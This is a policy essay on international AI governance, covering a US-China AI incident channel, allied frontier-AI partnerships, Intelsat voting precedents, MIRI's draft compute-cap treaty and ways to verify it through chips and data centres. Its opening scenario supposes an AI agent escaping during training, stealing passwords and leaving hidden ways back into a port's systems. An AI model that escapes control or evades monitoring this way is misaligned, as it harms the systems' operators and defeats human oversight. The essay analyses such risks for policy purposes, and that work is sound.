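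A channel that carries only notifications would be too slow in this case. Bessent has described the US-China channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, but Beijing would first need to ask whether an American agent was involved. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow on nuclear accidents allowed either side to inform the other or request information in an unexplained incident.

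The US government could answer only after the company had told it several things:

- which model was involved, and when it got out
- which systems it reached, and with what stolen passwords or software flaws
- whether the company has stopped it, and whether any copy or hidden way back in remains

The company would not need to disclose the model's weights or how it was trained. This fits a suggestion from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also cited by EconoTimes, that cooperation might begin with limited, nonsensitive technical information.

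Existing reporting deadlines are too long for a crisis. Under the two-day limit in the EU's Code of Practice, the first report could arrive five days after the agent got out. California's law on frontier models allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and a stopped port might not qualify.

Within an hour of the company's call, an American official could send Beijing a short message. The official would explain that a company's agent had escaped during training and that no government agency had directed it, state when the company had stopped it, and promise technical details later. The sender should probably be a duty officer with access to cyber specialists, not the Treasury staff who negotiated the channel. The Chinese recipient would need a direct line to the people investigating the port. Otherwise, the warning might reach a trade official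 while the security services planned a response.

Beijing would have no reason to trust the denial, since a government that had attacked the port would deny it too. The technical details would be more persuasive. If the Americans listed every stolen password and hidden entry point, Chinese engineers could check the list against their own logs and lock the agent out, and a spy agency would be reluctant to give up its access that way. Details of damage that the port's operators had not yet found would be especially convincing. But if the message came only after China had publicly accused the United States, it would look more like an excuse.

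An open-weight model would complicate the case. If criminals in a third country used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to attack an American port, Moonshot and the Chinese government might not know about it. The United States could still use the channel to ask for help, but China would have little to report. The two governments have not published a rule on whether such a case counts as an incident involving a Chinese model.

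### Whether either government would use it

Sceptics can point to Trump's remarks on September 24, the day of his talks with Xi in Washington, when he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The agreement that followed has no binding terms, so a government that conceals an accident breaks no deadline and faces no penalty.

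Both governments have reasons to conceal an AI incident. A warning would reveal that a company had lost control of a model, hint to the rival at what the model can do, and perhaps invite claims for damages. The company has much the same reasons not to tell its own government. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents. An AI accident is easier to hide than a radiation leak, unless it causes damage in another country. I therefore expect the channel to carry warnings about damage that the victim would notice anyway, and few about near misses inside a laboratory.

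Supporters reply that narrow channels have preceded larger agreements. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement. Washington and Moscow signed their first treaty limiting missile defences the day after the Incidents at Sea agreement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu for *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggests an effort to make stability more durable.

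The dates do not show that the channels led to the treaties, because negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958 and officials prepared both 1972 agreements for the same summit. The US-China record is less encouraging. Their militaries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea and added rules for encounters between ships and aircraft in 2014, but no arms control treaty followed. In September 2026 they were still promising a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

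## Four linked institutions, including a joint project by governments and companies

A warning sent through the US-China channel contains only what the sender chooses to disclose. Governments would know far more about frontier models if they helped to build them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading companies build these models together. This joint project would be the last of four institutions, after national rules, an international inspectorate and an agreement on chip exports. Belfield expects the scheme to take years or decades.

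### Chips as the common lever

| Institution | Task | Members | Powers | Nuclear precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Tell each government about the largest training runs on its territory | Developers and owners of large data centres | Risk assessment and perhaps approval before training, security rules, audits, control over release | Safety cases for power stations |
| International AI Agency | Set common standards, check compliance, spread the benefits of AI | Probably US allies, without China | Comparison of company documents with outside findings, then remote monitoring and eventually inspections | IAEA |
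| Secure Chips Agreement | Keep the most advanced AI chips from countries that fail the agency's checks | At its core the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | A chip registry, audits, export bans | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) |
| US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership | Train frontier models | The United States, its democratic allies and leading companies | First claim on the newest chips | A central enrichment plant that supplies power stations |

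The scheme relies on controlling access to advanced chips. A company that broke its country's rules could not accumulate the large stock of chips needed for frontier training. A country without adequate rules would fail the agency's checks, and members of the chips agreement would stop exporting chips to it. The partnership would get the newest chips first, so a company that wanted to train the largest models would have to join.

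Suppose a small country attracts AI companies by letting them train models in secret. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", like a tax haven. The agency finds that the country does not meet its standards, and chip exports to it stop. The chips already there keep working, but Belfield expects them to fall behind newer ones within months or years. A company could train a dangerous model on the old chips before the ban had much effect.

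The chips agreement copies Article III of the NPT, under which members may export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards apply to it. The agreement would affect few goods, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips. A registry could start with reports from just six companies. Belfield accepts that critics may call the agreement unfair, as they do the NPT, and that big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. The agreement would also do little to constrain its strongest member, because the agency could hardly cut the United States off from chips that American companies design.

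The other institutions depend on domestic regulation, which is now weaker in the United States than when Belfield wrote. At that time, an order by President Biden required companies to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his order of June 2026 rules out mandatory preclearance. Washington would find it hard to refuse chips to other countries because they lack rules that the United States also lacks.

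### Inside the partnership

Belfield's closest model for the partnership is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin developed for the United States and several allies. An ally's tier in the programme reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received and when it got its aircraft. Belfield notes that the programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

The partnership would start with a pilot. Its members would commit to buying the next generation of chips before manufacturers made them, build a cluster and train one frontier model, with tests before, during and after the run. Companies would supply the expertise, and the US government would arrange land, permits, energy and security. If the pilot went well, members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a bigger cluster. Eventually chip makers might sell their newest products only to the partnership, and private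 and national projects would merge into it.

Governments, technology companies and large investors would share the cost, but Belfield does not say in what proportions. He thought that by 2030 a leading training run could use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. The computing cluster for such a run would draw 5 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments would probably borrow their share, and a joint project would spread that debt over several countries.

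Belfield also leaves open who would own the models. The partnership could keep the weights and let users in member countries query the model through an API. Or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. The International AI Agency would monitor these licence holders for unauthorised copying. But a licence to run a model does not settle who owns it, and therefore who may sell it or who must pay for the harm it causes.

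Companies would gain public money, help with permits and power, and protection from state hackers, and they could still profit from the models. In return, they would give up their independence at the frontier. A company outside the partnership could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models, using chips the partnership no longer needed. Employees might have to accept vetting of their finances and private lives, ask permission to travel, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield admits that such security would slow research and drive some people away. He still prefers a partnership to nationalisation, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke long legal fights.

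Allies would have less formal power than their contributions might suggest. Belfield considers several voting systems but thinks the US government would reject them, since they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. He expects it to consult its partners and then decide. Allies could object or leave, and they have some leverage because the United States needs chips from Taiwan's TSMC and chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. They could also threaten to build a rival project, although Belfield doubts that East Asian countries would risk losing American military protection for one.

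This leverage would shrink once the partnership had trained a powerful model. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security agencies. An ally that left could withhold future supplies, but it could not take back the model it had helped to pay for. A junior partner can also be expelled. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkey had invested in the aircraft and made parts for it.

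Even without a vote, allies would learn about planned training runs, because the partnership would have to tell its members when a run was due, how long it would last, and how much compute and which data it would use. AISI learns these things only if a company agrees to share them.

### The projects called "CERN for AI"

People often describe a joint AI project as a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954. Member states fund CERN roughly according to the size of their economies. For 2026, Germany pays 20.4% and Estonia 0.17%, yet each has one vote on the governing council, which normally decides by simple majority. The finance committee gives large contributors more protection, since the states in favour must also provide at least 51% of contributions, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first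 financial year* (2026).

The comparison appeals to people for different reasons. CERN is international, publicly funded, open and home to equipment that no member could easily afford alone, and each proposal copies only some of these features. At least four kinds of project use the name:

- Some early plans were for a shared facility to help scientists use AI. International Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* dismisses these as too narrow.
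- A "CERN for AI for Good" would apply AI to public goods such as clean energy and medical research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, separates this from a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how to understand and control AI.
- A European institute would build leading models that people can trust. International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes a budget of €30–35 billion over three years.
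- A joint frontier project would combine work now split between rivals. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, compares today's AI industry to a world where one person has to put up each building because builders may not team up or do not trust each other's countries.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a similar hope. In January 2026 an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. He said "I think so" and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as artificial general intelligence (AGI) approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

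These projects would give governments very different levels of access to the most capable models. A safety laboratory would depend on companies for this access, and an essay from the think tank Chatham House warns that it could fall behind the companies or come under their influence. A joint frontier project would avoid this problem because its members would train the models themselves. But it would also produce the dangerous capabilities that governments want to monitor, which is why Belfield thinks CERN's openness to rival states would not suit it.

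### How Intelsat divided votes and ownership

Intelsat, a consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a closer precedent for sharing a commercial technology. Its first members signed an interim agreement in 1964. Each government could join directly or name a public or private body to take its place. The United States named COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created in 1962. COMSAT also managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites.

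The members owned the satellites jointly. Each member's quota, based on its expected use of the satellites, set its share of the ownership, costs and votes. The quotas below come from the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

| Member | Ownership and votes | Share of the estimated $200 million cost |
|---|---|---|
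| United States | 61.0% | $122 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| Canada | 3.75% | $7.5 million |
| Australia | 2.75% | $5.5 million |
| Japan | 2.0% | $4 million |
| Twelve others | 9.9% | $19.8 million |

The United States held 61 of the 100 votes, enough to win an ordinary vote alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, supporters needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in total. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so they could not act without the United States, but it also needed support from some of them. Britain and France could supply the missing votes, whereas Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5. If 60 days passed without agreement, the margin for some decisions fell to 8.5,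 and those three could then help the United States overcome European opposition.

Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and earlier members' quotas shrank in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

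To get a quick start, the United States agreed to a weaker position later. The permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), capped each board member at 40% of the votes. Major decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three board members, regardless of their share of the votes. The United States could still block the first route alone, but it needed three allies to block the second. Intelsat achieved global coverage by 1969. It later lost ground to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

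Forethought, a research group, concludes that a country with a large technological lead can gain from sharing control. The United States had the money and skill to build a satellite network alone, but it needed ground stations abroad, wanted influence in developing countries, and did not want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly. A frontier model, by contrast, works just as well if no other country takes part. Forethought replies that allies have more bargaining power in AI than they had in satellites because of their place in the chip supply chain. It concedes that AI's greater military value would make the United States less willing to share control.

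Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a tentative plan on this history. An "Intelsat for AGI" would own its models and hire one or more companies to develop them. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founding countries would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%. Companies would share in the profits but could not vote.

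Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Without the second condition, the United States could pass a major decision alone if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, because its 52% would become 52/77, or 67.5% of the votes. The plan's summary includes the founders' condition, but the attached draft treaty does not.

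### Objections to a single project

The most serious objection is that one project would concentrate power. Belfield accepts that the partnership might reduce the number of leading Western projects from about four to one. He replies that rising costs are already concentrating power, and that a project with several governments would face more debate than a secret national one. He also wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts, which would be a useful check, but the US government would still make the final decision and hold the hardware. Forethought's plan offers stronger protection because half the computing would be outside the United States, all the founders would have kill switches for the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted weights.

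Excluded states, above all China, might see the partnership as a threat. Belfield argues that a joint project would alarm them less than an American one, because Washington would struggle to persuade allies and companies to join a surprise attack in secret. The partnership could also show rivals some of its risk assessments and test results. This might calm a government that fears a sudden attack, but it would do little for one that fears falling permanently behind, since Belfield counts a "clear lead" over China among the partnership's main advantages. He recognises that a state in that position might resort to espionage, cyberattacks or threats of military strikes.

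Merging the leading projects would also end much of the competition between them, so developers would be under less pressure to cut corners on safety. The pressure would fall less if the partnership's lead were small, because it would still be racing any rivals outside it. Belfield concedes that the partnership would be more bureaucratic and might impose one approach where several companies would have tried different ones. Companies could still compete to adapt its models and build products.

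Money may be the biggest practical obstacle. CERN's members together contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs for 2026, based on France's 13% share of about 160 million. When Belfield wrote, companies and investors were already willing to put tens of billions of dollars into frontier AI, and he expected a leading cluster to need hundreds of billions by 2030. The proposed European institute's entire three-year budget would cover only a fraction of that. Belfield replies that a partnership can include private money instead of replacing it. But companies that can pay for their own clusters have less reason to accept public control, and those that supply most of the money can demand better terms.

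### What Belfield argues and what he assumes

Belfield argues that a joint project compares well with the alternatives. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, and the allied project comes first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. These ranks are his own judgements. He ranks the projects in the same order on three of the qualities (avoiding a race, staying peaceful and resisting misuse) for closely related reasons, so counting first places exaggerates the allied project's advantage.

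The comparison assumes that more compute will keep producing better models and that the cost will exclude almost everyone else. Belfield states these assumptions and says the case would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, better algorithms cut the compute required, or developers learned to spread training over many sites. Any of these would also weaken the chips agreement, because a country could then do more with fewer or older chips.

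He also expects export controls to keep China from competing at the frontier. The evidence since then is mixed. China has a small share of the world's AI compute, but Moonshot still built Kimi K3, and leading open models trail closed ones by only a few months on narrow hacking tasks. A lead that short would give the partnership little time to slow down for safety.

Finally, the design needs allies to trust the United States with the power to shut models off, which it already used on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. An ally asked to help pay for a cluster in the United States would have reason to demand the votes and kill switches that Belfield's partnership lacks.

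## A treaty limit on AI training, checked through chips and data centres

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop frontier training, which Belfield's partnership would allow to continue under shared control. The United States and China would ban AI training above a fixed amount of compute, bring other countries into the ban, and check compliance by tracking AI chips. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligent AI for about two decades. It would let a member keep its chips as long as inspectors could see what it did with them, whereas Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would deny new chips to a country that failed inspection.

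MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades, and they accept that governments lack the will for it today. Readers who think the danger is much smaller will find the sacrifice absurd. But a government that wanted only a looser limit or a short pause would need many of the same tools to check compliance. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a cap two years before MIRI's draft.

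### What the draft would ban

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval before the run, monitoring during it, approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, as further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4 and a tenth of the EU's threshold, which only triggers extra duties. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than that. People could go on using these models, but nobody could train them much further. Officials could allow exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

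For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would show inspectors all its code and data and estimate the compute. Inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A French company training a model of this size in France would therefore need approval from both the American and Chinese sides.

The chip rules would apply to any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep these clusters but have to house them in declared facilities. Within 120 days, each country would register the location, type and number of the chips in its clusters, with serial numbers where possible. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified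 their destruction. Factories that make AI chips would have to accept monitoring or stop making them.

Because better methods get more ability out of the same compute, the draft also restricts research on four subjects:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored facilities
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- better designs for those chips

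Officials would class each line of restricted work as "prohibited" or as "controlled", which means that governments monitor it. Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities. To enforce the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work in restricted fields and track where they work now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this conceivable.

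The closest American precedent for a ban on AI research is a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. Such a ban would affect far more people, many of whom now publish their work openly.

### Two governments in charge

A Coalition Technical Body would handle day-to-day inspections under an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. If a delay would be dangerous, the body's director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also run their own checks.

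Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, would be hard to include in a treaty with China. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

If one member suspects another of hiding a cluster, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The council can then order a "challenge inspection", the treaty's strongest form of inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these a year. But a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus, so China and the United States, the two countries that most need to trust each other, could each block one on their own territory.

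Penalties have the same weakness, because the council could order more monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions only if both founders agreed. The draft would therefore let any member act alone if it had credible evidence that someone was developing superintelligence. That member could seize chips, sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. It would have to explain its action publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action afterwards.

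A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice, four times what the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its registered clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea.

### Where to set the limit

An advanced AI chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice it spends part of its time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The length of a training run is then:

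time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about five years on 16 chips. The last column below gives the date by which Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to have registered clusters of each size.

| Chips in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
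| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 289 days | 79 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need two years, rather than five, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips are busy half the time and use less precise numbers to work faster. On either figure, a small unregistered cluster would be a slow way to break the ban. The treaty's text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the smallest ones would take two years to find.

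At the other end of the table, a site with 100,000 chips could run AI models for customers during the day and exceed the training limit in one night. Inspectors would therefore need to know how many chips a large data centre had and what they were being used for.

A higher limit would be much easier to check. A secret project would need about 8,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, and running them would take a large building and a lot of power. It would need only about 80 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time, and those fit in ten ordinary AI servers.

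However, algorithmic progress would erode this limit, as it erodes the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, after two years a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start, and after a little more than four years, one that needed 10²⁶. To keep the limit on ability the same, the treaty's members would have to lower the 16-chip line to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, when inspectors would have to look for single computers.

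Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. An inspectorate might get little warning of another such change. This is the best argument for the research ban. Without the ban, a government should expect its compute limit to last only a few years.

### How inspectors could check

The search for clusters would begin with sales records. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the special memory that AI chips need. Their records show who bought how many chips, but not where the chips go if buyers resell or smuggle them. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month if someone put them in one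 place. The sales records already exist, but sharing them would reveal companies' customers. Inspectors could limit this by checking only samples.

Satellites and electricity data help to find the largest sites. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Sites with more than about 10,000 chips usually have visible substations and give off a lot of heat. This method cannot find small clusters, since 16 chips draw about as much power as a home car charger. It also cannot show what a building is for, so inspectors would have to visit other sites that use similar amounts of power, such as aluminium smelters. Governments already watch each other from space, and the method exposes few secrets.

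Inspectors inside a building can easily tell whether it is a data centre. They can count chips, compare serial numbers, and install seals and cameras. American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But inspectors cannot tell what servers are computing by looking at them, and they will not visit a site that nobody suspects. They may also learn about a company's hardware and security, or get close enough to the model weights to steal them. Even so, visits could start sooner than any method that needs new equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that more physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet.

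Inspectors could also limit the speed of the network between chips. Chips constantly exchange results during training, but running a finished model needs much less communication. Slow connections would therefore let a data centre serve customers but make a large training run impractical. This method prevents a breach instead of detecting one. It uses slow cables, which are easy to buy, and exposes almost nothing because inspectors look at the cables and not at data. However, developers may learn to train models with less communication, which is one reason the draft bans research into such methods.

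A more ambitious version would record the traffic itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes devices, examined by both sides, that would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the operator's declarations. The recordings could contain a company's most valuable secrets, so they would have to be analysed on secured computers. Engineers still need to design or identify suitable devices, and researchers must work out how to analyse the recordings reliably.

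Inspectors can also test a declaration by having part of the work repeated. The operator keeps a log of what its chips did, inspectors choose samples at random, and a trusted computer runs the same code on the same data to check whether the results match. For example, a site running 10,000 chips for 30 days might perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would make up a tenth of the total. If the operator had logged that run as something harmless, 50 random samples would have a 99.5% chance of including part of it.

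Inspectors cannot sample work that is missing from the log. To detect it, they would measure the site's power use, estimate the total computation from that and compare the estimate with the declared amount. An error of 10% in the estimate would be as large as a forbidden run. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem at large plutonium plants.

Re-running work also requires the operator to load its code, data and model onto a computer that the other side trusts. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests building a data centre that both sides have checked, where such comparisons could run without revealing their contents. No such centre exists. Another difficulty is that AI chips do not always give exactly the same output when they repeat a calculation.

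### Guarantees built into the chip

A chip could instead keep its own record of what it has done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG, which places the AI chip and a second "guarantee processor" together in a sealed enclosure. The second processor monitors all data that enters or leaves the AI chip, and signs statements about it with a secret key. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases the key and can no longer sign statements.

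The processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything about the data. Of all the methods, this would reveal the most about compliance while exposing the fewest secrets. The processors could also enforce rules, such as by stopping a run that passes the limit. They might need an update every three months to keep working.

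The guarantee covers only chips that have the device, so inspectors would still have to search for others. Every government would also have to trust the factories that made the device. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design for this reason, but Baker and colleagues still count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems.

Some current AI chips can encrypt the data they process and confirm which software they are running, but no complete flexHEG exists. Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier estimate by Onni Aarne and others, expect that developing strong enough chip security will take two to five years. Adding it to chips that inspectors had already located might take another year or two.

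If the device can stop chips, whoever controls its rules could stop everyone's. MIRI's draft would give this power to the Executive Council when it could not verify compliance, so the United States and China together could switch off data centres in India or France. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. Countries that lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 would probably insist on being among those parties.

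### What people can report

Whistleblowers could expose violations without any new technology. A secret training project would involve researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. MIRI's draft would give them anonymous channels, offer asylum to them and their families, and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak out. Whistleblowers could also reveal violations that no sensor would detect, such as forbidden research on an ordinary computer.

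It is hard to predict how well whistleblower programmes would work. Baker and colleagues consider them ready to use but say the outcome depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A government can choose loyal staff and frighten the rest. Whistleblowers may also disclose secrets unrelated to a breach, so Baker and colleagues would limit the scope of their reports and keep them confidential.

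### Checks now or in five years

Harack and colleagues find that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if a treaty took effect today, but think states could do so with five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites and that militaries will use the same technology.

MIRI's draft would start right away with inspectors at the sites, and if they could not get enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner would have to switch it off. These positions are compatible. Governments could have an intrusive check fairly soon, which would leave many chips idle, or a less intrusive one in several years. The less intrusive check would be easier to negotiate, but the world would have more chips and better algorithms by then.

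Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic about verification. They describe six largely independent layers: security features in chips, recordings of network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. To cheat, a state would have to get past all of them. The layers based on people could start with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until research advances.

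Their study covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Their optimism therefore supports a limit of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP much better than MIRI's, and it hardly applies to clusters of 17 chips.

A newer problem is that existing models may become able to do AI research. Scher and colleagues focused on training because, in August 2025, models did not seem able to do much of this research. They warned that once models could, a treaty would also have to control how people use them, which takes more invasive checks. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), saying that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, a treaty that left existing models running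 could let those models do the research it forbids.

### Objections and replies

Foreign inspectors in private data centres, official lists of researchers and remote switches for chips would give governments powers they could easily abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people could end up controlling it. This argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence soon. A more practical response is to restrict inspections to large clusters and keep the results confidential, as Baker and colleagues suggest. That would protect most people who own a few chips, but officials would still question researchers about their work, whatever hardware they used.

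Critics can also argue that a determined state would hide a site, and Scher and colleagues admit that they cannot predict how well their measures would prevent this. But the state would also need a supply of unrecorded chips, a source of power and a team that kept the secret for months, and intelligence agencies might detect any of these. This reply is convincing for a site with tens of thousands of chips. For a cluster of 80, it depends on the research ban, because so small a cluster would be dangerous only if research produced better methods.

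The treaty limit would mean losing large benefits. Training models like Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 would almost certainly be illegal. Existing models would keep working and specialised tools could still improve, but people would give up whatever better general models might have done for them in medicine, science and everyday work. Scher and colleagues accept this loss to avoid a greater one. Anyone who thinks that developers can make advanced AI safe as they go along will disagree, and no inspection method can resolve that disagreement.

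Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the hardest case. They will not want foreigners in their data centres, so the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Those are also the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues think that detailed rules on AI weapons would be difficult to verify even after five years of work. Verifying a limit on training requires less information, since inspectors need to know only whether a large run took place, not what the resulting model does. Armed forces and intelligence agencies might accept a sealed device that reported only this, if both sides trusted it.

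Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to the treaty. An early stage includes secure communication between American and Chinese officials, yearly confidential disclosures about important AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 covers a small part of this stage, but they have announced nothing comparable on disclosures or training runs.

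### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company can also slow down without a treaty. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as a sequel to a September essay that called for slower AI development. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

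The delay may well make that model safer, but it may do much less to slow AI development as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough.

Competition is one reason a long delay by one company can have a small effect. Suppose company A would finish a model on March 1 and company B would finish an equally capable one on March 10. If A waits six weeks, or even a year, the world gets that level of ability only nine days later. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If both had to wait six weeks, neither could overtake the other by ignoring the delay, and the model would arrive six weeks late.

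Work inside the company also continues during a delay. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for AI research, and Amodei has proposed that all companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waits of 14 and 60 days in the AI Futures Project's model. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The delays were this short because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The results come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact numbers deserve little trust.

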